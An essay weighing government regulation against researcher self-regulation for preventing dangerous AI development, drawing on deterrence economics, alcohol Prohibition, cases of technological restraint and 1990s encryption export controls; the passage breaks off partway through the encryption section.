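# Government regulation or researcher self-regulation: which can prevent dangerous AI development?

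## The question and the terms of the debate

Most proposals for preventing dangerous AI development rely on either government regulation or self-restraint by the people who build AI. Regulation includes laws, licences and bans, along with officials who can enforce them. Developers may also hold back out of conscience, because of their training, or for fear of losing colleagues' respect or customers' business. Biologists, nuclear engineers, chemical companies and governments all faced some version of this choice before it arose for AI.

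Sceptics of regulation point out that banning something people want seldom eliminates it, and they expect that a ban on AI research would lead researchers to continue in secret. Supporters of regulation answer that self-regulation binds only the developers who agree to it, and that the least careful developers have no reason to agree.

### What the words mean

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. People often say "regulation" when they mean a ban, but most regulation allows an activity under certain conditions.

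| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Binding rules that a public authority makes and backs with penalties or orders | A law obliges AI developers to report serious accidents and fines those that stay silent |
| Prohibition, or ban | A rule that forbids an activity outright, as opposed to setting conditions on it | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop germ weapons |
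| Licensing | A rule that an activity may go ahead only with a public authority's prior permission | No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it |
| Self-regulation by an individual | Rules that a researcher sets for herself | A computer scientist swears never to work on machines that could displace humanity |
| Self-regulation by a profession | Rules that practitioners agree on and enforce among themselves | Biologists agree in 1975 on which gene-splicing experiments nobody should do |
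| Self-regulation by a company | Rules that a firm writes for its own staff and products | A developer publishes the tests that its models must pass before release |
| Self-regulation by an industry | Rules that rival firms adopt together | A trade association writes a safety standard and expels members that ignore it |
| Professional norm | A shared expectation about proper conduct, which conscience, reputation and colleagues uphold | Colleagues shun a scientist who invents data |
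| Education | Teaching people about a danger so that they choose to avoid it | A computer science degree includes a course on AI accidents |
| Market discipline | Pressure towards safety from customers, investors, insurers and the risk of lawsuits | An insurer charges more to cover a riskier system |

Working arrangements often combine several of these. At American universities, institutional review boards decide whether an experiment on human subjects may go ahead. This resembles licensing, except that the researchers' own institutions run the boards, under federal rules. Market discipline also depends on the state, since an injured customer can sue only where a court will hear the case. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines two more hybrids: registers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), and "regulatory markets",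 in which private firms compete to supply oversight while a government sets the results they must achieve.

"Dangerous AI development" covers three activities: training a model, using it within the company (for instance to write software or run experiments), and releasing it to customers or the public. A law on sales doesn't cover the first two. Neither does a promise not to release a model, because the developer can still use it internally, where a theft or an accident can do harm.

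The debate is mostly about very large harms. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. They called a risk catastrophic if it might do serious damage on a global scale and kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatened human extinction.

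"Preventing" dangerous AI development can mean stopping it permanently, delaying it, or making it less likely, and the same case can be a success by one of these meanings and a failure by another. The writer Bill McKibben, arguing that AGI research should stop, cited China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Neither precedent is therefore an example of a permanent stop, but both are impressive examples of delay if McKibben has the history right, and even a ten-year delay might be worthwhile if safety researchers used it well. Making dangerous development less likely is the most modest aim, and its success is the hardest to observe because nobody can count the accidents it averted.

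### The sceptic's argument

The case for trusting researchers over legislators runs like this:

1. People evade bans on things they want.
2. Many people want advanced AI, and they can easily hide the work of developing it.
3. A ban on AI development therefore restrains only the law-abiding.
4. Researchers who understand the danger restrain themselves.
5. Education therefore prevents more dangerous development than law does.

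Whether laws can prevent dangerous AI development is a separate question from whether researchers' consciences can. Someone who thinks bans are useless and researchers are reckless would have little hope for either approach.

A ban that some people evade may still deter others who would have gone ahead without the threat of a penalty, so evasion does not show that bans restrain only the law-abiding. Objections to bans also do not automatically apply to other laws. A developer has much less to gain by hiding from a rule that requires a safety test than from one that closes the laboratory. Restraining the law-abiding is also valuable if they are the people likely to cause the harm, and the builder of a dangerous model may well be an established company that intends to obey the law.

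Trust in researchers' consciences depends on their motives, because a researcher can understand a danger and still not give up a prize to avoid it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) recalled that the physicists at Los Alamos started work on the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first, and carried on after Germany surrendered. Before the first test they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. They understood the danger well, but they were working for a government at war, which limits what the story can prove about a civilian laboratory. The risk analyst Seth Baum has examined at length whether researchers' own motives are as reliable a safeguard as the sceptic assumes.

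### The regulator's argument

Supporters of regulation begin with the developer's situation and say less about the developer's character:

1. Competition punishes a developer that holds back alone, because rivals take its customers, investors and staff.
2. Much of the harm from a dangerous system falls on outsiders, so the developer weighs only part of the cost.
3. Good intentions vary from one developer to the next, and so do opinions about the danger.
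4. Only a rule that binds everyone therefore holds.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller for a version of the first point. Each developer reasons that if it declines a risk, somebody else may take it first, and the more developers there are, the more risk they all accept. The race between AI companies has since made this reasoning familiar.

Harm to outsiders matters because a company can profit from releasing a system that society would be better off without. Suppose a system would earn its maker $1 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the gain, so society should want the system withheld. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the maker is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to release the system. This limits market discipline,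 because the threat of a lawsuit loses force once the possible damage exceeds what the defendant could pay.

Showing that only a universal rule would hold does not show that anyone can make one. Competition works against laws as well as promises. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short guide to the early debate, credits Mohit Kaushal and Scott Nolan with observing that regulations give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them. Kaushal and Nolan preferred public funding for projects that meet set criteria. The problem is harder between countries, because a state that restrains its own laboratories may encourage a rival to hurry. The two camps can therefore agree that competitive pressure is strong, but they disagree about how easily developers can hide and whether one government, or several together, can regulate enough of them.

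### From Joy's essay to the first legal proposals

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published his essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He wrote about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds machines on the scale of molecules. The products of these technologies might copy themselves, and small groups might make them with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large facilities. He thought the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons turned that step into international law.

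Joy did not think this would be easy to repeat. It would take verification, in which outsiders check whether people keep a rule or a promise. Inspectors can verify a ban only as well as they can tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and the new technologies' widespread commercial uses made that difficult. Joy therefore also asked scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if they would suffer greatly for it. Enforcing his ban would thus depend on researchers acting on their consciences, although the essay is usually remembered as a call for prohibition.

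*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published the following month, called relinquishment unrealistic. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis gave fuller reasons why bans on AI research were "certain to be ineffective". He argued that states would not give up a technology with such military value, and that an American ban would only increase hostile states' incentive to develop it. A treaty would face all the obstacles to nuclear disarmament, and worse ones. A nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI and a researcher can follow them "in a garage". Governments would struggle to enforce a ban even at home, because residents could earn so much by breaking it.

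McGinnis was just as dismissive of Joy's oath. He argued that many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecast, that governments would not let others keep it, and that private industry would pay too well for breaking it. Even a willing scientist, he added, could not tell beforehand which discoveries would advance AI. So he agrees with the sceptic about evasion but not about self-restraint. Instead of an oath, he proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists award government grants to projects that advance AI with safeguards attached. He gave norms somewhat more credit when he restated the case in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He thought malevolent AI was more likely to come from less free societies, because researchers there would face less criticism for building it.

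Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, were more optimistic that researchers would accept oversight. Review boards have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s, and in their view these boards have managed to regulate experiments despite limited formal powers. They also cited the guidelines on recombinant DNA that biologists drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975, which scientists had largely followed even though a violator might have gained a competitive edge. They proposed similar boards for AI, in which experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Restrictions on work that might lead to AGI would range from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. The proposal is weaker outside universities.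 A board can threaten the grants, publications and employer's goodwill that a university scientist needs, but Yampolskiy and Fox named no authority that could make a private company hand over its plans.

By the mid-2010s private companies were doing much of the important work on AI, and the lawyer Matthew Scherer saw this as a reason to think AI could be regulated after all. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) first explained why regulation looks hopeless. AI development can be discreet (it needs little visible infrastructure), diffuse (contributors may live far apart), discrete (people may design components separately, without coordinating) and opaque (outsiders may be unable to see how the system works). His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it, and those who gave a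 location were spread over four countries.

Even if a lone programmer could build advanced AI, a large company or government might do it first. Scherer observed that Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, and that Google's large competitors all had their own AI projects. If advanced AI also turned out to need enormous computing power, governments and large corporations might be the only bodies able to build it for many years, and regulators already know how to find them. Frontier models have needed that much computing power so far, and they come from well-known companies with very large data centres. However, individuals matter again once a developer publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download, copy and modify its trained parameters.

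Scherer proposed a new agency that would test AI systems and certify the safe ones. Developers could still release uncertified systems, but they would face stricter liability. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. A victim of a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages. One weakness of the scheme is that it relies on lawsuits, which come after the damage. Scherer conceded that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, an approval process like the one for drugs might be necessary. He also sketched a more market-based alternative, in which developers would have to buy insurance and the premiums would reflect the danger.

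Sotala and Yampolskiy collected further proposals. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. Wilson outlined a treaty under which member states would have to regulate a line of research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good. They still supported regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they admitted that they did not know which form would work best. They also thought that rules may fail if developers privately regard them as a nuisance and follow only the letter. This point draws on both camps, because it implies that a law works partly through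 the education of developers.

The sceptical position also has a legal version, which opposes new statutes but keeps existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence, against statutes written for one technology at a time, arguing that such statutes entrench established firms and suppress experiment. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe a similar view among libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who want government to enforce existing laws and encourage industry to set voluntary standards. Neither position relies on researchers alone, since the courts remain available, but both give up the power to intervene before harm occurs.

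### Five questions for every case

Experience with regulating alcohol, gene editing or nuclear power can inform the debate about AI only to the extent that the circumstances are similar. Five questions help show how similar they are.

- Whom did the measure have to restrain? Millions of drinkers pose a different problem from a few hundred biologists or half a dozen companies.
- How visible were they? A power station cannot hide. A small laboratory can, and so can a copy of a computer file.
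- What did a breach cost the person who committed it? The answer may be prison, a fine, a lost career or nothing at all, and it means little until one sets it beside the gain.
- Who checked? An inspector with a right of entry learns things that a company's own report may leave out.
- How much harm could one breach do?

The last question changes what counts as success. If a law against drinking stops half the drinking, it does perhaps half the good intended. But suppose twenty developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A measure that makes ten of them perfectly safe still leaves a chance of about 18 per cent, and one that makes all but one safe leaves 2 per cent.

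## Alcohol prohibition and the claim that bans do not deter

The sceptic's first premise is that people evade bans on things they want. The usual example is Prohibition, the period from 1920 to 1933 when the United States outlawed the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. Americans kept drinking, gangsters took over much of the trade, and voters eventually got rid of the law. Sceptics often add the examples of cocaine, heroin and doping in sport, and conclude that a ban on AI would drive its development underground.

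Critics use this argument against the campaign to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot, and American legislators have introduced bills for such a ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an attack on an earlier petition, gives the usual reply that only outlaws would then build superintelligence. It argues that research would move to China and other countries outside the ban, North Korea or Iran might pursue it covertly, and criminals could work from leaked code.

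The analogy holds only if Prohibition failed to reduce drinking and AI resembles alcohol in the ways that made the law fail. Both claims are weaker than people commonly assume.

### What Prohibition did to drinking

The Eighteenth Amendment and the Volstead Act, which put it into effect, forbade people to make, transport, sell, import or export any drink containing 0.5 per cent alcohol or more. They did not forbid drinking, and a household could keep alcohol for its own members and guests. The law also allowed medicinal liquor and sacramental wine.

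Illegal alcohol sales went unrecorded during Prohibition, so economists have to infer how much people drank. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption during Prohibition*, used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to between 60 and 70 per cent. By these estimates, the ban lost about half its effect, but Americans still drank roughly a third less than before.

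Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests are imperfect measures of drinking. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, but the liver partly recovers when a drinker stops, so deaths can fall quickly after a drop in drinking and rise only slowly after an increase. Arrests depend on how strictly the police enforce the law as well as on how many people are drunk.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall the law caused, because the indicators were already dropping steeply in the late 1910s. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates across states and found that state bans had made little difference, although federal measures before 1920 may have contributed to the early decline. They estimated that national Prohibition cut cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* suggests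 that drinking rebounded partly because the recovery from the recession of 1920 and 1921 let people afford illegal liquor again. If so, the recession had caused some of the initial fall.

Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal suppliers may have evaded the law so cheaply that prices barely rose.

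Other scholars think the law worked better than its reputation suggests. In Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 essay, the historian J. S. Blocker cites official sales records, which resumed after repeal. They show Americans of drinking age consuming 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year each, against 2.6 gallons before Prohibition. *Legalise it*, by Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka in VoxEU, puts the fall between 1910 and 1934 at 63 per cent and says consumption did not recover until 1973. These comparisons probably overstate the law's effect, because sales records miss what bootleggers still sold in 1934 and the country was then deep in the Great Depression. But poverty cannot explain why drinking stayed low through the prosperous 1950s.

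Prohibition probably reduced drinking, perhaps by a third in its later years and perhaps by much less. It reduced the legal industry far more. Blocker reports that the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and the number of wineries fell from 318 to 27. Small producers took over and changed what people drank. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* explains that avoiding detection was the largest cost of selling illegal liquor, which favoured strong, compact drinks over bulky ones. Beer prices rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits prices by only 270 per cent.

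The ban also caused deaths, as did its repeal. Repeal let each locality choose its own liquor laws, so Jacks and his co-authors could compare places that allowed sales with places that did not. In cities, legal sales were associated with a 14.7 per cent fall in homicides and a 10.1 per cent fall in deaths from other accidents, including poisonings, which together came to about 3,400 fewer deaths a year. But they attributed about 4,500 extra infant deaths a year to repeal, possibly because some pregnant women drank more.

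The evidence on other drugs mostly concerns violence. In *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, Miron (1999) found that homicide rates rose when the government enforced drug and alcohol bans more strictly, even after he allowed for the age of the population, gun availability and the state of the economy. This harm is a serious objection to drug bans, but it does not show whether they reduce drug use. Similarly, positive tests in sport show that some athletes dope despite the rules, but not how many would dope without them.

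Prohibition's repeal is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Blocker notes that voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, in 1928, when speakeasies were flourishing. Voters turned against the ban four years into the Depression, after campaigners argued that legal alcohol would bring back jobs and tax revenue. A ban on AI could lose support in the same way if a recession made the lost income hard to bear.

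### When a penalty deters

Prohibition's enforcement was poor. The federal government and the states shared the job, and many states did little of it. How much that mattered depends on why people obey laws they dislike, and most economists start from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker treated an offence as a choice like any other. In his model a person breaks the law when

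p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y) > U₀

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the penalty expressed in money, and p is the probability of conviction. U measures how much the person values each outcome, and U₀ is the value of the best lawful alternative. Somebody who cares only about average returns will break the rule if the extra income from the offence, compared with the lawful alternative, exceeds the probability of conviction times the penalty.

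Suppose a company could make $300 million by secretly training a forbidden model, and would otherwise earn nothing from the same staff and computers. If the fine is $2 billion and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $200 million, so the company trains the model. If inspectors double the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $400 million and the company obeys the ban. Doubling the fine to $4 billion instead would also raise the expected penalty to $400 million, but only if the company could pay it. A company worth $2.5 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss would be $250 million and it would still train the model.

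The company is much easier to deter if it has a profitable legal alternative. If it could earn $250 million by training a permitted model with the same resources, breaking the law would gain it only an extra $50 million. The original fine and 10 per cent chance would then be more than enough to deter it.

Becker's model also includes a term for everything else that affects the choice to break the law, and one of his examples was a greater willingness to obey the law because of "education". Education, the sceptic's preferred remedy, is therefore part of the same equation as fines and policing. A company with conscientious engineers needs less monitoring, and inspections catch some of the people whom education has not reached.

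The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and found that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment, a conclusion he restated in his essay *Deterrence*. His finding suggests that a government would deter crime poorly if it caught few offenders and punished them severely. In the simplest version of the model, that policy would save money on police and judges while keeping the expected penalty the same.

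Some of the best studies Nagin cites concern sudden changes in the severity of punishment. When Richmond, Virginia, began sending gun offenders to federal courts with much longer sentences, researchers found no effect on gun homicides. Young men in one survey believed their risk of jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points when they reached adulthood, but their reported offending did not clearly change. California's law imposing 25 years or more for a third serious offence did reduce arrests among people with two convictions by about 20 per cent, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit.

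By contrast, a randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. Punishment was very likely in that trial, but it was also unpleasant. Nagin argues that a penalty has to be severe enough to matter, but that making it harsher beyond that level adds little deterrence. He suggests that much of the deterrence comes from arrest itself, because it brings shame and the loss of a job whatever the court decides.

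Companies may not respond to penalties as car thieves do. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's review by the research arm of the US Justice Department, says that harsher punishments fail to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. A large AI company has lawyers who know the penalties. It may therefore respond to the size of a fine more than a burglar responds to the length of a sentence, at least until the fine exceeds what it can pay.

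Research on corporate offending is thinner and less consistent. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found that laws and punishments had no significant deterrent effect on companies when used alone. Regulatory policies such as inspections did have a significant effect, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred most reliably. The paper recommended regular inspections with a cooperative or educational component, which counts against treating education and regulation as alternatives.

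CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a Justice Department rating based on an earlier review by several of the same researchers, is more negative. It found that laws, regulatory policies and punitive sanctions had no significant effect on companies, and rated the whole approach ineffective. All the company studies behind that rating compared firms at a single point in time. Such studies can mislead because regulators tend to inspect firms they already suspect, so inspections and offences appear together even if inspections reduce offences. The evidence only moderately supports frequent checking over large fines.

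### How far AI resembles alcohol

The historian Ian Tyrrell, whom Blocker quotes, thought each restricted drug needs separate study of how people produce it, what it is worth to illegal traders, how easily they can hide it, and what harm it does. AI also needs separate study on these points.

The analogy is weakest on production. Anyone with sugar, yeast and a bucket can make alcohol, but only a few companies can build frontier models. Those companies look more like the 1,300 breweries that the government closed than the home distillers it could not shut down. This could change as computing gets cheaper. The comparison already fails for open-weight models, because a ban on training new models would not recall the copies that people have downloaded.

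A data centre that trains frontier models needs a great deal of electricity and is hard to conceal, but outside observers cannot easily tell what its computers are doing. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, contrasted this with nuclear power, where anyone who starts building a reactor is soon noticed, while a centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that the US government would not launch Prohibition-style raids on AI companies and would have to rely on them to certify their own compliance, and that a breach would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower.

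In Becker's terms, p would then be close to zero and no fine would make up for it. But Brookings assumed that the government would lack the people and equipment to check for itself. Inspectors with a right to enter large data centres and examine their records would be much more likely to detect violations than an observer at the gate, though they would have less chance of catching a company that spread its work over many small sites or bought smuggled chips. A limit on computing power may also reward developers who find ways to build capable models with less of it, much as Prohibition led bootleggers to switch from beer to whisky.

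Millions of people already had a habit of drinking when Prohibition began, but nobody has a habit of using superintelligence, because it is not for sale. It is usually easier to keep a product off the market than to remove it. Demand for superintelligence is still strong, however. As Mindplex points out, it comes from investors and armed forces. They have more money than bootleggers' customers did, and the armed forces may belong to the government that is supposed to enforce the ban.

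Fewer people break a ban that leaves an acceptable substitute legal. Under Prohibition, the legal substitute for beer was "near beer", which had almost no alcohol, and few drinkers wanted it. Blocker thinks that a milder law permitting beer and light wine might have survived the Depression. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* concludes that later partial prohibitions brought substantial health benefits with acceptable drawbacks and without much enforcement. A ban limited to superintelligence would leave most uses of AI legal, so most customers would have little reason to go to an illegal supplier, but a government that expected superintelligence to win wars would not see legal AI as a substitute.

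Bootleggers took advantage of borders, and AI developers could do so even more. After repeal, infant deaths rose as much in dry counties with a wet neighbour as in wet counties, apparently because people drove across the county line to drink. A national ban on AI would have the same weakness, because customers could reach a foreign system over the internet and an accident abroad might do harm everywhere. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes and disputes several predictions that only a world police state could enforce a lasting ban. The breweries modestly support its view, since they closed even though the authorities enforced Prohibition badly.

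### When one breach may be enough

A ban does not have to be perfect to be useful. Kotsko argues in *Every law is unenforceable* that no law stops everyone, and that nobody proposes to legalise drunk driving because some people still do it. That is a complete answer to the sceptic for drunk driving, because each driver the law keeps off the road makes everybody a little safer, whatever the others do.

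A sceptic can accept everything above about Prohibition and still doubt that a ban would be enough for AI. Korzekwa observes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice the waste of one. A single powerful AI system, however, might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban as effective as the restrictions on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

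As with the twenty developers above, if each producer of a dangerous system independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk rises with the number of producers.

| Producers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

A ban that stops half of a hundred producers barely reduces the chance of disaster. One that stops ninety reduces it from near certainty to 40 per cent, which is a large improvement but still an intolerable risk. There are already few frontier AI developers, so AI is near the lower end of the table, where removing each producer makes a noticeable difference.

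If the 5 per cent is an annual risk, ten producers working for ten years run the same total risk as a hundred working for one year. A ban that some producers evade therefore mainly delays the danger. *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay about technology in general, objects to bans on nearly the same grounds, arguing that they are in effect postponements.

The calculation assumes that a ban leaves the remaining producers no more dangerous than before. The sceptic denies this, because people who work in secret can't consult outside experts or report accidents. Suppose a ban reduces ten open developers to three hidden ones, but secrecy raises each one's risk of causing a disaster from 5 to 20 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster would rise from 40 to 49 per cent. If secrecy only doubled each developer's risk, to 10 per cent, the chance would fall to 27 per cent. Hiding might also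 reduce the risk, since developers with fewer chips and staff may be unable to build anything very powerful. Much of the disagreement about AI bans comes from different guesses about how much secrecy adds to the risk and how much a shortage of chips and staff reduces it. Alcohol prohibition provides little evidence about either.

### Technologies that nobody built

Prohibition also comes to mind readily because it failed in public, while few people remember the technologies that were considered but never built. Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that this makes observers too pessimistic about restraint, and he collected forgotten cases to correct the impression.

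States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust". In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This belief deterred them even though they faced no risk of punishment.

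Maas's list is also biased. It includes some projects that ended because they were too expensive or seemed unlikely to work, and these are not examples of restraint. He acknowledges that the motives are hard to separate, although he finds a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive. The famous failures and the forgotten successes are both unrepresentative, so nobody can use them to calculate how often bans work.

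AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to deal with the problem of motive by definition. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. Korzekwa drew lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments.
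- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. No vaccine developer ran one until after regulators had approved several vaccines by other methods. Ethical objections, which review boards enforce, have kept such trials rare.

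Korzekwa concluded that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. His examples are not clear cases of either government regulation or self-regulation. In geoengineering, restraint came mostly from a professional norm, but the norm was fragile. After one eminent scientist, Paul Crutzen, published a paper on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. In nuclear power and medicine, the norm was mainly that people should obey the regulator. Korzekwa's biggest doubt was whether anybody had been strongly tempted. Society would gain from a cooler planet or earlier vaccines, but no single company could have collected most of that value, whereas AI companies expect to collect a great deal of the value from AI.

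Maas gave a similar warning about his own cases. Restraint was easier when a project took many years, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. A half-finished nuclear-powered aircraft earned no money, whereas each new AI model can bring in revenue that helps pay for the next. Restraint was also easier when one institution controlled the technology and could end it with a single decision, but AI has many developers in several countries. Public aversion helped too, though in 2022 Maas judged it absent or weaker for AI. A year later Korzekwa thought the public was ready to support concrete limits, but that breaking the rules to build AI did not yet seem as villainous as building an unauthorised reactor.

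## Export bans on encryption software and AI chips

The United States has twice used export controls to keep a computing technology from foreign users: strong encryption software in the 1990s and, since October 2022, the chips that train and run advanced AI. Export controls require sellers to get a license for sales abroad, and they work as a ban when officials refuse nearly every application. People evaded both sets of rules, but chips were much harder to get than software. Anyone could copy an encryption program for almost nothing, whereas only a few factories can make the chips, and smuggling them took front companies, forged papers and billions of dollars.

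### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when IBM and several academics developed methods that businesses could use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted legal control over the new research. Diffie and Landau recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the agency hoped an academic committee would recommend limits on publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion.

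The government had more success with exports. It treated encryption as a munition, so each foreign sale needed its own licence. Approval took weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, which a company selling through dealers often could not do. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security to quickly approve exports of products with keys of no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a well-designed code, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as much work to break as a 40-bit one.

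The previous year the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not test in court whether the First Amendment protected the book.

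Others did go to court. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that requiring a licence to publish encryption code online violated his freedom of speech. A federal appeals court sided with him in May 1999 but later withdrew its decision so it could rehear the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers these First Amendment challenges and encryption export bills then before Congress.

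By then foreign customers could buy encryption from many other suppliers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22 per cent more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed campaign against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count also does not show how many people used the products. A 1996 government study, which the paper also describes, found that American software still dominated the world market.

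That dominance made the controls more effective than the story of PGP suggests. Most people never looked for an encryption program, so their messages were secure only if the software they already used had encryption built in. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for customers at home would have been expensive and would have made it obvious to foreign buyers that theirs was weaker, so many companies sold weak encryption to everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that no law limited the use of encryption within the United States, and that the administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy.

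Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls were "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, both in the United States and abroad. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports, and opponents of the controls might have preferred to call them futile. In 2000, encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications, partly because it was difficult and expensive to build into existing systems. Nobody has reliably separated the effect of the law from the effect of cost. The delay helped the NSA either way, because its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, and encrypted messages stood out while they were rare.

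The controls lost support as they became more expensive. In the 1950s American companies had few foreign customers for the controlled products, but by the 1990s a ban on exporting a product could ruin it. The German company Brokat captured about half of the European market for internet banking software because it offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the new rules allowed keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan to add "recovery" features, which would let someone other than the user retrieve the key.

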